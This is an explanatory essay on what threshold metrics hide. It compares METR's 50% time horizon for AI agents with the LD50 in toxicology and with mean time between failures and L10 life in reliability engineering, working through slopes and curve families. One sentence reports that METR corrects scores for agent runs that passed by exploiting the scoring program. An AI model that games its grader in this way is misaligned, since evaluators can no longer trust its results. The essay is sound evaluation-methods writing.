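# What Single-Threshold Metrics Hide About AI Reliability

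## What do an LD50, a half-life and a 50% time horizon have in common?

A threshold metric is a single number that marks where a curve crosses a chosen level, usually one half. In toxicology, the LD50 ("lethal dose, 50%") is the dose of a substance that kills half of the animals that receive it. In physics, the half-life is the time in which half of the atoms in a radioactive sample decay. Since 2025, researchers have also used a threshold metric for AI agents called the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. An AI agent here is an AI model with software that lets it run commands on a computer, see the results and continue until it submits an answer.

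### Three curves

To find an LD50, a toxicologist gives groups of animals different doses and counts the deaths in each group. Suppose that 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight kills one animal in ten, 20 milligrams kills five and 40 milligrams kills nine. Deaths plotted against dose form a rising curve, and the LD50 is the dose that kills half the animals, here 20 milligrams per kilogram. Each animal gives one result, dead or alive, and can't be tested again. Toxicologists settled on the middle of the curve largely because, with a small number of animals, they can estimate that point more precisely than the ends.

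A half-life is read from a falling curve of survival against time. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so half of a sample remains after eight days, a quarter after sixteen and an eighth after twenty-four. The halving is regular because the hazard, which is the rate of failing at a given moment given no failure so far, is constant. An atom of iodine-131 that has lasted a month is exactly as likely to decay in the next hour as a newly formed one. The hazard for car tyres rises as they wear. An engineer can still report the time by which half of a batch has failed, but half of the remaining tyres will then fail in less time than the first half took. The half-life therefore fixes the entire survival curve for atoms, while the equivalent number for tyres fixes only one point on theirs.

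For an AI agent, the success curve plots the probability of completing a task against the task's human time, which is the time a skilled person needs for it. The curve starts high, for tasks that take a person a few seconds, and falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% and 99% horizons are defined the same way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines p(t) as the agent's chance of success averaged over all tasks in some population with human time t, and the horizon at level q as the inverse function, p⁻¹(q).

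The inverse exists only if the curve falls steadily and reaches the chosen level, and either condition can fail. For example, an AI that succeeded at least 80% of the time on every task human experts can complete would have an infinite 80% horizon.

Human time is an unusual choice for a horizontal axis because it is measured on people, not on the agent being tested. The dose in an LD50 is given to the animal itself, and the time in a half-life passes for the atom itself, but the evaluator assigns a human time to each task before any agent attempts it. Human time is useful only to the extent that tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. This holds fairly well on the software tasks behind the published horizons. In the study that introduced the metric, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks in AI models' average success. It may not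 hold elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian point to an earlier attempt to extend the method to questions about videos, where human time and AI success were barely related.

### How METR obtains a horizon

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes its procedure. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks but kept the same basic procedure.

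The work begins with the tasks themselves. The 2025 study used 170 of them, from three collections:

- SWAA has 66 single-step questions that take a person between one and thirty seconds. One example lists four file names and asks which file is most likely to contain a password.
- HCAST contributed 97 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, from about a minute to about thirty hours. In a 56-minute example, the agent has to write a script that converts data from one format to another after working out the rules from sample files.
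- RE-Bench contributed seven research problems in machine learning, each meant to occupy an expert for eight hours.

Every task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. By 2026 the set had grown to 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, in a version called Time Horizon 1.1.

Next, METR measures how long people take to do the tasks. The professionals it hired for HCAST worked in the same computing environment as the agents, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours give two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) Kwa and colleagues chose it because the times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and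 because it predicted the AI models' success better than the ordinary average did. Where METR had no usable timing, a researcher or outside expert estimated the length. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the 228 tasks as estimated this way. Discarding failures probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are, since fewer than half of the human attempts at many of them succeeded.

The agent then attempts every task several times, starting afresh each time. The 2025 study used about eight runs per task, and METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives six as the usual number in 2026. The scoring program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Some tasks have a graded score, such as how fast a program runs, and for these METR sets the pass mark at the level human experts reached. A run that gets most of the way to the mark therefore counts the same as one that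 achieves nothing. Staff also look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program, and correct their scores.

METR now has a table of human times and success rates for each agent. It fits an S-shaped curve to the table by logistic regression, a standard method that finds the curve under which the observed passes and failures are most probable. Each agent's curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its position and one for how steeply it falls. Large families of near-identical tasks could dominate the result, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen tasks then has four times the influence of a standalone task, instead of sixteen times.

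The last step is to find the human completion time at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, that time was 59 minutes. To estimate how much this figure could vary by chance, Kwa and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times, drawing first task families, then tasks within those families, then runs, and recalculated the time for each sample. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval.

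These are the steps METR used up to mid-2026. That November, it published a further round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

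### What the number does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person takes to do the task, not the time an agent can work before it breaks down. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write in one go what a programmer would build up in stages, so a two-hour task may take an agent well under an hour. The agent's working time does not enter the calculation, so an agent could run unattended for a week and still have a horizon of ten minutes.

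The 50% time horizon is also different from the longest task an agent has completed. In the 2025 data, OpenAI's o1 completed some tasks that took people more than four hours, but its 50% time horizon was 39 minutes. *METR Time Horizons*, a page where the research group Epoch AI republishes the figures, opens by basing the number on "the longest task that the model can complete", although it later correctly describes the horizon as the task length at which the chance of success crosses 50%.

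For METR, a long task is one where each step depends on earlier steps, such as debugging a system in which every repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. An agent therefore does not reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks.

A time horizon also depends on whose time is measured. METR's contractors were skilled but new to each problem. On real issues from one of METR's own software projects, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models' success rates on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A one-hour horizon is therefore best read as an hour of work for a capable newcomer, which might take someone who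 knows the project only a few minutes.

Finally, an agent with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do what an employee does in an eight-hour day, because the horizon describes only the kinds of task in the set, which are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for sixteen sources of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a need to coordinate with others. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than eight, while they estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. Each additional source was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than expected from the task's length.

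### Location and slope

The logistic curve that METR fits has the formula

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. The published version looks different, because Kwa and colleagues write it with logarithms, but it is the same curve. The expression (t/h)^β is the odds of failure. When t equals h it is 1, whatever β may be, so the odds are even and the agent succeeds half the time.

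h sets the curve's location. Changing it moves the curve left or right without altering its shape, provided the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so that each doubling of human time takes up the same width. Changing β tilts the curve around its midpoint. On a task twice as long as the agent's horizon, the chance of success is 20% with β = 2 (odds of four to one against), 33% with β = 1 (two to one against), and 41% with β = 0.5 (about 1.4 to one against).

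The logistic is one curve family among several, a curve family being the mathematical form that an analyst chooses to fit to the data. The exponential is simpler:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay with human time in place of elapsed time. It corresponds to a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed faces the same risk of failure in each extra minute of human time. Whether agents behave this way is an empirical question, but if they do, the 50% time horizon determines their whole success curve, as the half-life determines the decay curve for iodine, because there is no separate slope to estimate.

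The Weibull family, which engineers use for the lifetimes of components, has the exponential as a special case:

p(t) = exp(−ln 2 · (t/h)^κ)

The factor ln 2, about 0.693, makes the curve pass through one half at t = h. When κ, the Weibull shape parameter, equals 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to the exponential. The hazard rises over time when κ is above 1 and falls when κ is below 1, in which case each further minute carries less risk the longer an agent has survived. The choice between curve families is less settled than readers might assume from the published charts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared several curves on task families left out of the fitting. The Weibull predicted success about as well as the standard logistic, and a logistic with one slope shared by all the AI models did best.

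The table gives the success rates of four imaginary agents. Each has a 50% time horizon of exactly one hour.

| Human time of the task | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 0.5 | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 89% | 99% | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 67% | 84% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% | 6% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | under 0.01% | 6% |

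If plotted, the four curves would meet at one hour and diverge on either side. The agent with β = 0.5 fails a third of the fifteen-minute tasks, while the exponential agent fails about a sixth. At four hours, the β = 0.5 agent still completes a third of the tasks, while the exponential agent nearly always fails. Someone with a backlog of short routine jobs would want the exponential agent, but someone who can run many attempts at a hard problem and recognise a successful one might prefer the β = 0.5 agent.

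The same formula gives the horizon at any other level of success. For the logistic curve, set p equal to 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β) and turn both sides upside down, so that 1/p = 1 + (t/h)^β. Subtract 1, take the root of order β and multiply by h:

p-horizon = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the formula gives h, the 50% horizon. At p = 0.8 the bracket is one quarter, so an agent with a one-hour 50% time horizon has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes if β = 1 and less than 4 minutes if β = 0.5. The corresponding formulas are h · log₂(1/p) for the exponential and h · (log₂(1/p))^(1/κ) for the Weibull. They give 80% horizons of about 19 and 6 minutes, respectively, for the other two agents in the table.

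The calculation also works backwards, so anyone who has both horizons from a logistic fit can recover β and redraw the fitted curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15, a ratio of roughly four, which means a slope close to 1. The β in these formulas goes with natural logarithms, while Nguyen and Fithian measure slope per doubling of human time, so their β has to be divided by 0.693 before it goes into the formula.

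None of this is possible with the 50% time horizon alone. All four agents in the table would appear at the same height on METR's chart, because it doesn't show the slope. The chart also leaves out the high-reliability end of the curve, where success is above about 90%, and that end depends heavily on the slope. With a one-hour 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 36 seconds if β = 1 and less than half a second if β = 0.5. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

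A single point also hides how much tasks that take humans the same time differ in difficulty for an agent, because the curve averages over them. Nor does it show how uncertain the estimate is. METR estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so if the reported horizon is one hour, the true value could be anywhere from thirty minutes to two hours.

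## What did toxicology learn from the LD50?

John William Trevan, a pharmacologist at the Wellcome Physiological Research Laboratories, introduced the LD50 in 1927 to make drug testing more consistent. Manufacturers could not obtain insulin, digitalis (a heart drug made from foxgloves) and several other medicines in chemically pure form, so they tested the strength of each batch on animals, but the results were unreliable. The National Institute for Medical Research rejected some insulin batches that Trevan had passed, and he later said that neither laboratory "had really done an adequate assay" (quoted in *John William Trevan*, a memoir by a former trainee; Gaddum, 1957).

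When *The Error of Determination of Toxicity* (Trevan, 1927) was published, toxicologists described a poison by its "minimal lethal dose". They gave each of several animals a different dose, noted the smallest that killed, and assumed that it would kill any normal animal while smaller doses would kill none. Trevan showed that no such dose exists. The amount of poison needed to kill an animal varies within a species, so the share of animals that die rises gradually with the dose. The dose of cocaine that killed all the mice was about four times the dose that killed only an occasional one, and for dysentery toxin the ratio was about twenty. Two laboratories could therefore report very different minimal lethal doses for the same poison. Trevan proposed replacing the term with LD50, for the dose that kills 50% of animals, and LD25, LD75 and so on for other percentages.

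### Why Trevan chose the median

One practical reason was that a tester can find the LD50 by moving the dose up or down until about half the animals die, without mapping the rest of the curve.

The statistical reason is less obvious, because the number of deaths in a group varies most when each animal has an even chance of dying. Trevan calculated that if 30 mice receive the LD50, anywhere from 7 to 23 of them may die. But the tester wants to know the dose, and the error in the dose depends on the steepness of the curve as well:

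error in dose ≈ error in percentage killed ÷ steepness of the curve at that point

The curve is steep in the middle, so even a large error in the percentage killed corresponds to a small error in the dose. It is almost flat near the ends, where one death more or less can correspond to a large change in dose. Trevan calculated this effect for cocaine in groups of 30 mice. If 15 die, the highest dose that could plausibly have produced that result is 1.34 times the lowest. If 27 die, the ratio is 1.58, and if all 30 die, there is no upper limit. Precision was best at about 40% mortality and nearly constant from 20% to 60%, so the median was a convenient choice within a broad range of good ones.

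The LD1, the dose that kills one animal in a hundred, is much harder to measure than the LD50. If a tester gave 30 animals the LD1, there would be about a three in four chance that none died, and the tester could not then distinguish that dose from a harmless one.

The LD50 also suited Trevan's purpose, which was to compare batches of the same drug. In the insulin tests, which used convulsions instead of death, 30 mice received the new batch and 30 received a standard preparation. The mice's sensitivity changed over time. On one occasion they needed doses 54% larger than usual, but the increase was the same all along the curve, so the ratio between batch and standard did not change. Trevan predicted from the shape of the curve that the results of single tests would have a standard deviation of 12.45% around the true value. The observed standard deviation averaged 12.65% across twelve batches.

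One point on the curve is enough to compare batches of the same drug because their curves have the same shape, so a batch that is twice as strong as the standard at the median is twice as strong at every other point. But Trevan's examples showed that different poisons have curves of different shapes. For drugs with a stable LD50, he wanted laboratories to report the slope with it.

### Two substances with the same LD50

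Probit analysis became the standard way to estimate both numbers. It assumes that each animal has its own lethal dose and that the logarithms of these doses follow a normal distribution. According to Gaddum, Trevan showed in 1931 that most of the drugs he tested fitted this pattern. The American biologist Chester Bliss named the method in 1934, shortening "probability unit" to "probit".

The analyst first converts each percentage of deaths into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes about −1 and 84% becomes about +1. Plotted against the logarithm of the dose, the S-shaped curve then becomes a straight line, which the analyst fits to the data. The LD50 is the dose at which the line crosses zero. The probit slope, b, is the number of standard deviations the line rises for each tenfold increase in dose. In symbols, the proportion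 killed by dose d is

P(d) = Φ(b · log₁₀(d / LD50))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since Φ(−2.326) is 0.01, the LD1 is LD50 × 10^(−2.326/b).

Suppose two substances both have an LD50 of 100 mg/kg, but one has a probit slope of 2 and the other a slope of 10. The formula gives an LD1 of 100 × 10^(−1.163), or 6.9 mg/kg, for the first and 100 × 10^(−0.2326), or 58.5 mg/kg, for the second.

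| | Slope 2 | Slope 10 |
|---|---|---|
| LD1 | 6.9 mg/kg | 58.5 mg/kg |
| LD10 | 23 mg/kg | 74 mg/kg |
| LD50 | 100 mg/kg | 100 mg/kg |
| LD99 | 1,456 mg/kg | 171 mg/kg |
| Killed by 50 mg/kg | 27% | 0.13% |
| Killed by 10 mg/kg | 2.3% | practically none |

A rule that allowed exposure up to a tenth of the LD50 would be very safe for the substance with slope 10, but at that limit the other substance would kill about one animal in 44. Real poisons differ less, but still substantially. If Trevan's lowest and highest doses are roughly the LD1 and LD99, cocaine has a probit slope of about 8 and dysentery toxin a slope of about 3.6. The four imaginary AI agents with the same one-hour horizon differed on short tasks for the same reason.

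A straight probit line can also hide a mixed population. Trevan imagined a group in which half the animals are of a sensitive variety and half are of a resistant one. A dose of 3 units kills 96% of the sensitive animals and 4% of the resistant ones, so it is the LD50 of the whole group, yet hardly any animal has an even chance of surviving it. The true curve has a kink in the middle, but in small groups chance variation hides it, and the results appear to fit a smooth curve with a gentler slope than either variety has. An LD1 calculated from that curve would be wrong.

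### Safety margins

Pharmacologists often summarise a drug's safety by its therapeutic index, LD50/ED50, where the ED50 is the dose that has the desired effect in half of those treated. Because both doses are medians, the index contains no information about the slope of either dose-response curve.

A drug with an ED50 of 10 mg/kg and an LD50 of 100 mg/kg has a therapeutic index of 10. If both curves have a probit slope of 10, the ED99, which works in 99% of animals, is 17 mg/kg, and the LD1, which kills 1%, is 58.5 mg/kg. A vet could treat nearly every animal successfully and stay well below the LD1. If both slopes are 2, the ED99 is 146 mg/kg and the LD1 is 6.9 mg/kg, so a dose large enough to work in 99% of animals would kill 63% of them. The ratio LD1/ED99, sometimes called the certain safety factor, is 3.4 for the steep curves and about 0.05 for the shallow ones. A ratio below 1 means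 that the doses needed for near-certain benefit overlap with those that kill. The therapeutic index does not show this overlap, because it is 10 in both cases.

LD1/ED99 is harder to measure because it relies on the parts of the two curves where data are scarcest. It also depends on which family of curves is fitted. A logistic curve through the same LD50 and LD10 as the substance with slope 2 gives an LD1 of 4.6 mg/kg instead of 6.9, and an experiment of ordinary size could not show which is right. The ratio measures the right thing, but a single calculated value deserves less confidence than a therapeutic index from the same experiment.

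### Variation between laboratories

By the 1970s, regulators were asking for an LD50 for many kinds of chemical and treating it as a fixed property of the substance. Trevan's comparison with a standard had cancelled out changes in the animals, but the LD50 of a new chemical was measured without one. The result depends on the animals' strain, age, sex and diet, and on the temperature, caging and even season. Using more animals reduces chance error within one experiment, but not these differences between experiments.

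In 1977 the Commission of the European Communities had 65 laboratories in eight countries measure the LD50 of the same five chemicals in rats. *Intercomparison study on the determination of single administration toxicity in rats* (Hunter, Lingk and Recht, 1979) reported large differences between laboratories and suggested that differences in procedure had caused them. The Commission then organised a second study with a common protocol, which brought the total to 100 laboratories in 13 countries, and early results indicated much better agreement. A common protocol makes results more repeatable, but it can't show which test conditions best represent human exposure.

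Published LD50s for the same substance still vary widely. A US government review, *Draft In Vitro Acute Toxicity Test Methods BRD* (2006), collected LD50s for 72 substances and discarded studies with unusual methods. Among substances with more than one remaining value, the highest was on average 4.1 times the lowest. For the pesticide triphenyltin hydroxide, it was 26 times the lowest.

In *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies* (2022), Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues gathered 5,826 LD50s for 1,885 chemicals. From the spread of repeated studies, they estimated a margin of uncertainty of about a factor of 1.7 in either direction. An LD50 of 5,000 mg/kg therefore represents a range from about 2,900 to 8,700. They could not explain the variation by the chemicals' structure, physical properties or uses, and concluded that it probably came from the animals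 or the test procedure. They could not separate those two causes because they lacked the details of many individual studies.

### The end of the classical test

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes the test methods that most regulators accept, adopted the classical LD50 test as Guideline 401 in 1981. The guideline described the LD50 as a fairly coarse measurement, useful mainly for classification and labelling. In *The regulatory use of the LD50 test*, Carstensen, Knudsen and Meyer objected that the guideline still called for at least 30 rats. European law at the time sorted chemicals into three broad classes, with limits at 25, 200 and 2,000 mg/kg, and they argued that a few animals would usually be enough to classify a chemical.

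Animal welfare eventually decided the matter. OECD (2001) called the classical method "the most heavily criticised test in terms of animal welfare", and gave this as the main reason for developing three alternatives. According to OECD's *Test No 401 Acute Oral Toxicity*, the organisation deleted the guideline on 17 December 2002. The replacements are:

- **The fixed dose procedure (Guideline 420)** uses doses of 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 mg/kg. Testers look for "evident toxicity", which *New supporting data to guide the use of evident toxicity* (2023) defines as clear signs that a higher dose would kill.
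- **The acute toxic class method (Guideline 423)** also works through set doses with small groups, but uses deaths to place the substance in a hazard class. It gives an LD50 only if at least two doses kill some of the animals but not all.
- **The up-and-down procedure (Guideline 425)** doses one animal at a time. The next animal receives a lower dose if the previous one died and a higher dose if it survived, so the doses settle around the LD50.

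The fixed dose and acute toxic class methods need five to nine animals, according to the Canadian Council on Animal Care's page *Acute Mammalian Oral Toxicity*. Using fewer animals limits what the tests can measure. In *John William Trevan's Concept on Median Lethal Dose (LD50/LC50)*, Sadasivan, Katsumi and colleagues (2021) complain that the current tests provide no information about the dose-response curve. In the up-and-down procedure, testers have to assume the curve's slope. Unless they have a better estimate, they change the dose by a factor of 3.2 at each step, which corresponds to a probit slope of 2.

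This loss matters little for classification. The international labelling system (GHS) places substances in five categories of acute oral toxicity, with limits at 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 mg/kg. The LD50s that Karmaus and colleagues collected run from 0.02 to 10,000 mg/kg, a 500,000-fold range, and differences in slope have little effect by comparison. For example, a substance with an LD50 of 5,000 mg/kg and a probit slope of only 2 has an LD1 of 343 mg/kg, still far above an LD50 of 5 mg/kg. Using death as the common endpoint also lets regulators compare chemicals that poison the body in different ways.

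The ranking becomes unreliable when two LD50s are close. A substance with an LD50 of 60 mg/kg and a slope of 10 looks more dangerous than one with an LD50 of 100 mg/kg and a slope of 2, but the second kills 1% of animals at 6.9 mg/kg, while the first takes 35 mg/kg to do so. Even the broad categories used on warning labels vary between repeated studies. Karmaus and colleagues found that a repeated study put a chemical in the same category only about 60% of the time, although most disagreements were between neighbouring categories.

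### The benchmark dose

Regulators who set limits for food additives or pesticide residues need to know about doses that harm very few people, often over years of exposure. The LD50 is of little use for this, so regulators traditionally relied on the "no-observed-adverse-effect level" (NOAEL), the highest dose in a study that showed no detectable harm. The NOAEL's main fault is that a weak study tends to give a higher, more permissive figure. With only ten animals in a group, a dose that harms one animal in ten will leave the whole group unharmed about a third of the time.

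The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) now prefers the benchmark dose. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method. Assessors first choose a benchmark response, a small but biologically relevant change from the untreated animals. They then fit a range of curves to the results at all doses and average the curves, so that the answer does not depend on a single curve family. The benchmark dose is the dose at which the averaged curve reaches the chosen response.

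EFSA then normally bases its limits on the lower end of the uncertainty interval, called the BMDL. Given the data and the curves, there is a 95% probability that the true benchmark dose is above the BMDL. A small or noisy study widens the interval and lowers the BMDL, so poor data lead to a stricter limit, the reverse of what happens with the NOAEL. Evaluators could report a lower bound for an AI agent's time horizon in the same way. More and colleagues also ask for the upper bound, because the ratio between the two bounds shows how uncertain the estimate is. They warn that if the interval is very wide, even the BMDL may be an unsuitable basis for a limit.

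The benchmark dose is still a threshold metric, but it depends on the slope near the low end of the curve. With a benchmark response of 10%, a common choice for effects that an animal either has or does not have, the two substances in the table would have benchmark doses of 23 and 74 mg/kg, despite their identical LD50s. Assessors rarely choose a much lower response, because few experiments use enough animals to measure one. To set a daily intake that should be safe for people, they divide the BMDL by an overall uncertainty factor, commonly 100, which allows for differences between species and between individuals.

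## What did reliability engineering learn from mean time between failures?

Reliability engineers usually use a mean to summarise how long equipment lasts. They use the mean time to failure (MTTF), the average life of a unit, for parts that nobody repairs, such as light bulbs. They use the mean time between failures (MTBF) for equipment that returns to service after repair, such as aircraft engines. Disk manufacturers use the two terms interchangeably.

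A mean leaves out much of the same information as an LD50, although it is not strictly a threshold metric because it depends on the whole survival curve. For example, two kinds of equipment can have the same mean life and fail at very different ages.

### Estimating a mean before most units have failed

Engineers can rarely wait for every unit to fail, so they calculate mean time between failures (MTBF) by dividing the total running time of all the units by the number of failures. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a study written at United Airlines for the US Department of Defense, gives an example with 50 newly installed jet engines. During the first 2,000 hours, 21 engines failed after running for a combined 18,076 hours. The other 29 ran for the full 2,000 hours each, or 58,000 in total. The MTBF was therefore 76,076 ÷ 21, or about 3,620 hours, although no engine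 had run for more than 2,000. The engines that failed had run for an average of 861 hours.

As a rate, the figure is sound: there was one failure for every 3,620 hours of engine operation. To predict how long an engine will last, however, an engineer has to assume something about the hazard at ages that no engine has reached. The usual assumption is that the hazard stays constant, which gives the same exponential curve as radioactive decay (researchers have also tried it on AI agents):

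S(t) = exp(−t/m)

Here S(t) is the share of units still working after time t, and m is the mean life. When t equals m, S(t) is exp(−1), so only about 37% of units survive to the mean. Half have failed by 0.69m, and the mean is later than that because a few very long-lived units pull it up.

A disk drive's MTTF describes its failure rate during its intended service life, typically five years. The manufacturer estimates a yearly failure rate from stress tests or earlier products, then converts it into hours. If the MTTF is one million hours, a thousand drives running for a year accumulate 8.76 million hours, so about nine of them, or 0.9%, should fail. Because one million hours is 114 years, people can easily mistake the figure for the drive's expected life. The average drive would last that long only if drives never wore out. eWeek's *Hard Disk MTBF* pointed out that hard drives had existed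 for only about 50 years at the time.

If the hazard is not constant, the MTBF also depends on how long the owner keeps each unit. Nowlan and Heap had more extensive data on the same type of engine, measured from its last visit to the workshop. These engines would have lasted 1,811 hours on average if left in service until they failed. If the airline removed every engine at 1,000 hours, 30.8% would fail before then and the average running time would be 838 hours, giving an MTBF of 838 ÷ 0.308, or about 2,700 hours. Removing engines early raised the MTBF because the hazard rose with age. The chance of failing in the next 200 hours was 7.5% for an engine that had run 800 hours and 11.4% for one that had run 1,800 hours.

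### The bathtub curve

A hazard can fall, stay constant or rise as equipment ages. It falls when some units leave the factory with defects, such as a bad solder joint, because those units fail early and the sound ones remain. It stays constant when failures come from outside events, such as a bird flying into an engine, that are equally likely to hit old and new units. Wear, corrosion and metal fatigue make it rise.

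In the bathtub curve, the hazard starts high, falls during the first weeks or months, stays low for most of the unit's life, and then climbs as the unit wears out. Equipment that follows this curve benefits from a trial run before delivery and from replacement shortly before wear-out begins.

United Airlines plotted the hazard against age for many aircraft components over several years, to make sure that lengthening the intervals between overhauls was not making its aircraft less reliable. Nowlan and Heap report that only 4% of the components followed the bathtub curve. Another 2% had no early peak but did have a clear wear-out age, and 5% became steadily more likely to fail without any such age. For the remaining 89%, the hazard was constant, sometimes after an early rise or fall, with no wear-out zone.

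Nowlan and Heap attribute this to the complexity of the components. A tyre or a brake pad has one main way to fail, and most fail at a similar age. A generator can fail in dozens of ways, each with its own typical age, so generators fail at widely varying ages. Replacing a generator at a fixed age therefore prevents few failures. It can even cause some, because a newly overhauled unit may have a fault that the old one did not.

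These percentages count types of component at one airline, so they can't be applied directly to other machines. But they do show that an engineer needs the hazard at each age to decide whether to replace a part early. Nowlan and Heap call the overall failure rate "too simple a measure" for that purpose. They list six things an engine "life" of 2,000 hours could mean, including that no engine fails before 2,000 hours, that half do, or that 2,000 hours is the average age of the engines that failed. They conclude that a stated life means nothing without a probability of surviving that long.

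### Three parts with the same mean life

The Weibull family covers all three kinds of hazard. To work with means, engineers usually write its curve as

S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where κ is again the shape, and η (eta) sets the time scale in place of the median. The mean life is η · Γ(1 + 1/κ), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions.

Suppose two types of part have a mean life of 1,000 hours, but one has shape 1 and the other has shape 3. For shape 1, Γ(2) is 1, so η is 1,000 hours. For shape 3, Γ(4/3) is 0.893, so η is 1,000 ÷ 0.893, or 1,120 hours. Setting S to 0.9 gives the time by which a tenth of the parts have failed, η · (−ln 0.9)^(1/κ). Since −ln 0.9 is 0.105, that time is 105 hours for shape 1. For shape 3 it is 1,120 times the cube root of 0.105, or 529 hours. The table adds a type of part with a falling hazard.

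| | Shape 0.5 (falling hazard) | Shape 1 (constant hazard) | Shape 3 (rising hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean life | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 1% have failed by | 3 minutes | 10 hours | 242 hours |
| 10% have failed by | 5.6 hours | 105 hours | 529 hours |
| 50% have failed by | 240 hours | 693 hours | 991 hours |
| Still working at 1,000 hours | 24% | 37% | 49% |
| Still working at 3,000 hours | 9% | 5% | practically none |

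The parts also need different maintenance. If a mechanic replaces the shape 3 part every 500 hours, only about 8.5% fail before replacement. The same schedule doesn't reduce failures of the shape 1 part, because its hazard is constant. It would increase failures of the shape 0.5 part.

### Why bearing makers quote L10

A designer choosing a bearing for a gearbox needs to know when the first failures are likely, because one broken bearing can stop the whole machine. Bearing makers therefore quote the L10, or B10, life, which is the running time or number of revolutions that 90% of bearings reach under a stated load. In the example, the shape 3 part has a B10 life five times as long as the shape 1 part, even though their means are the same.

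L10 is a threshold metric, equivalent to a 90% horizon for an AI agent. Trevan recommended the median for poisons partly because it was easy to measure, but bearing makers chose a point closer to what their customers care about. L10 is also practical to test, because a tester can estimate it once a modest share of the bearings have failed, whereas the mean depends on how long the most durable ones last.

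Even so, 90% survival may be too low for a machine with many bearings. If ten bearings all run to their L10 life and fail independently, the chance that none has failed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The designer then needs to know when a smaller share of bearings will have failed, and L10 alone does not give that time. For example, if two types of part both have a B10 life of 500 hours, one with a Weibull shape parameter of 1 would reach 1% failures at 48 hours, and one with a shape parameter of 3 would reach it at 228 hours.

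### Disk drives in use

Data centres run thousands of similar drives and record each replacement, so researchers can compare their logs with the manufacturers' figures. For *Disk failures in the real world* (2007), Schroeder and Gibson collected seven sets of these records from supercomputing sites and internet companies. The records covered more than 100,000 drives from at least four manufacturers, over periods from one month to five years.

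The datasheets gave MTTFs of 1 to 1.5 million hours, or failure rates of 0.58% to 0.88% a year. The sites replaced an average of 3% of drives less than five years old each year. The rate for individual groups of drives ranged from 0.5% to 13.5%.

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of failure. Customers replace a drive when it fails their own tests, and one manufacturer told Schroeder and Gibson that it found nothing wrong with 43% of returned drives. Even if only the other 57% of replacements count as failures, the rates are more than twice the datasheet figures in most cases. The datasheets also assume suitable temperatures and workloads, which data centres do not always provide.

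The replacement rate also rose with age, much earlier than the bathtub curve suggests. The best evidence comes from a supercomputer with about 3,400 drives and five years of records. Early in the drives' life, the rate nearly doubled from one year to the next. By the fourth and fifth years, it was seven to ten times the datasheet rate, although the drives were still within their intended life. There was little sign of early failures, but manufacturers and installers may have removed faulty drives before the records began.

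An industry association had already proposed replacing the single MTTF with four, for months 1–3, 4–6, 7–12 and 13–60. This would have shown any early failures. However, the last figure would have averaged over four years, and Schroeder and Gibson found that the failure rate kept rising during that time.

The supercomputer's failures also came in clusters. After a week with many replacements, the expected number for the next week was about nine times as high as after a quiet week. Ageing explains some of this, but the difference was still nearly twofold within the third year alone. Clustering matters for storage systems that rebuild a failed drive's contents from the other drives, because they may lose data if another drive fails during the rebuild. Two drives failed within the same hour four times as often as an exponential curve predicted, so a calculation based on the MTTF would underestimate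 the risk of losing data.

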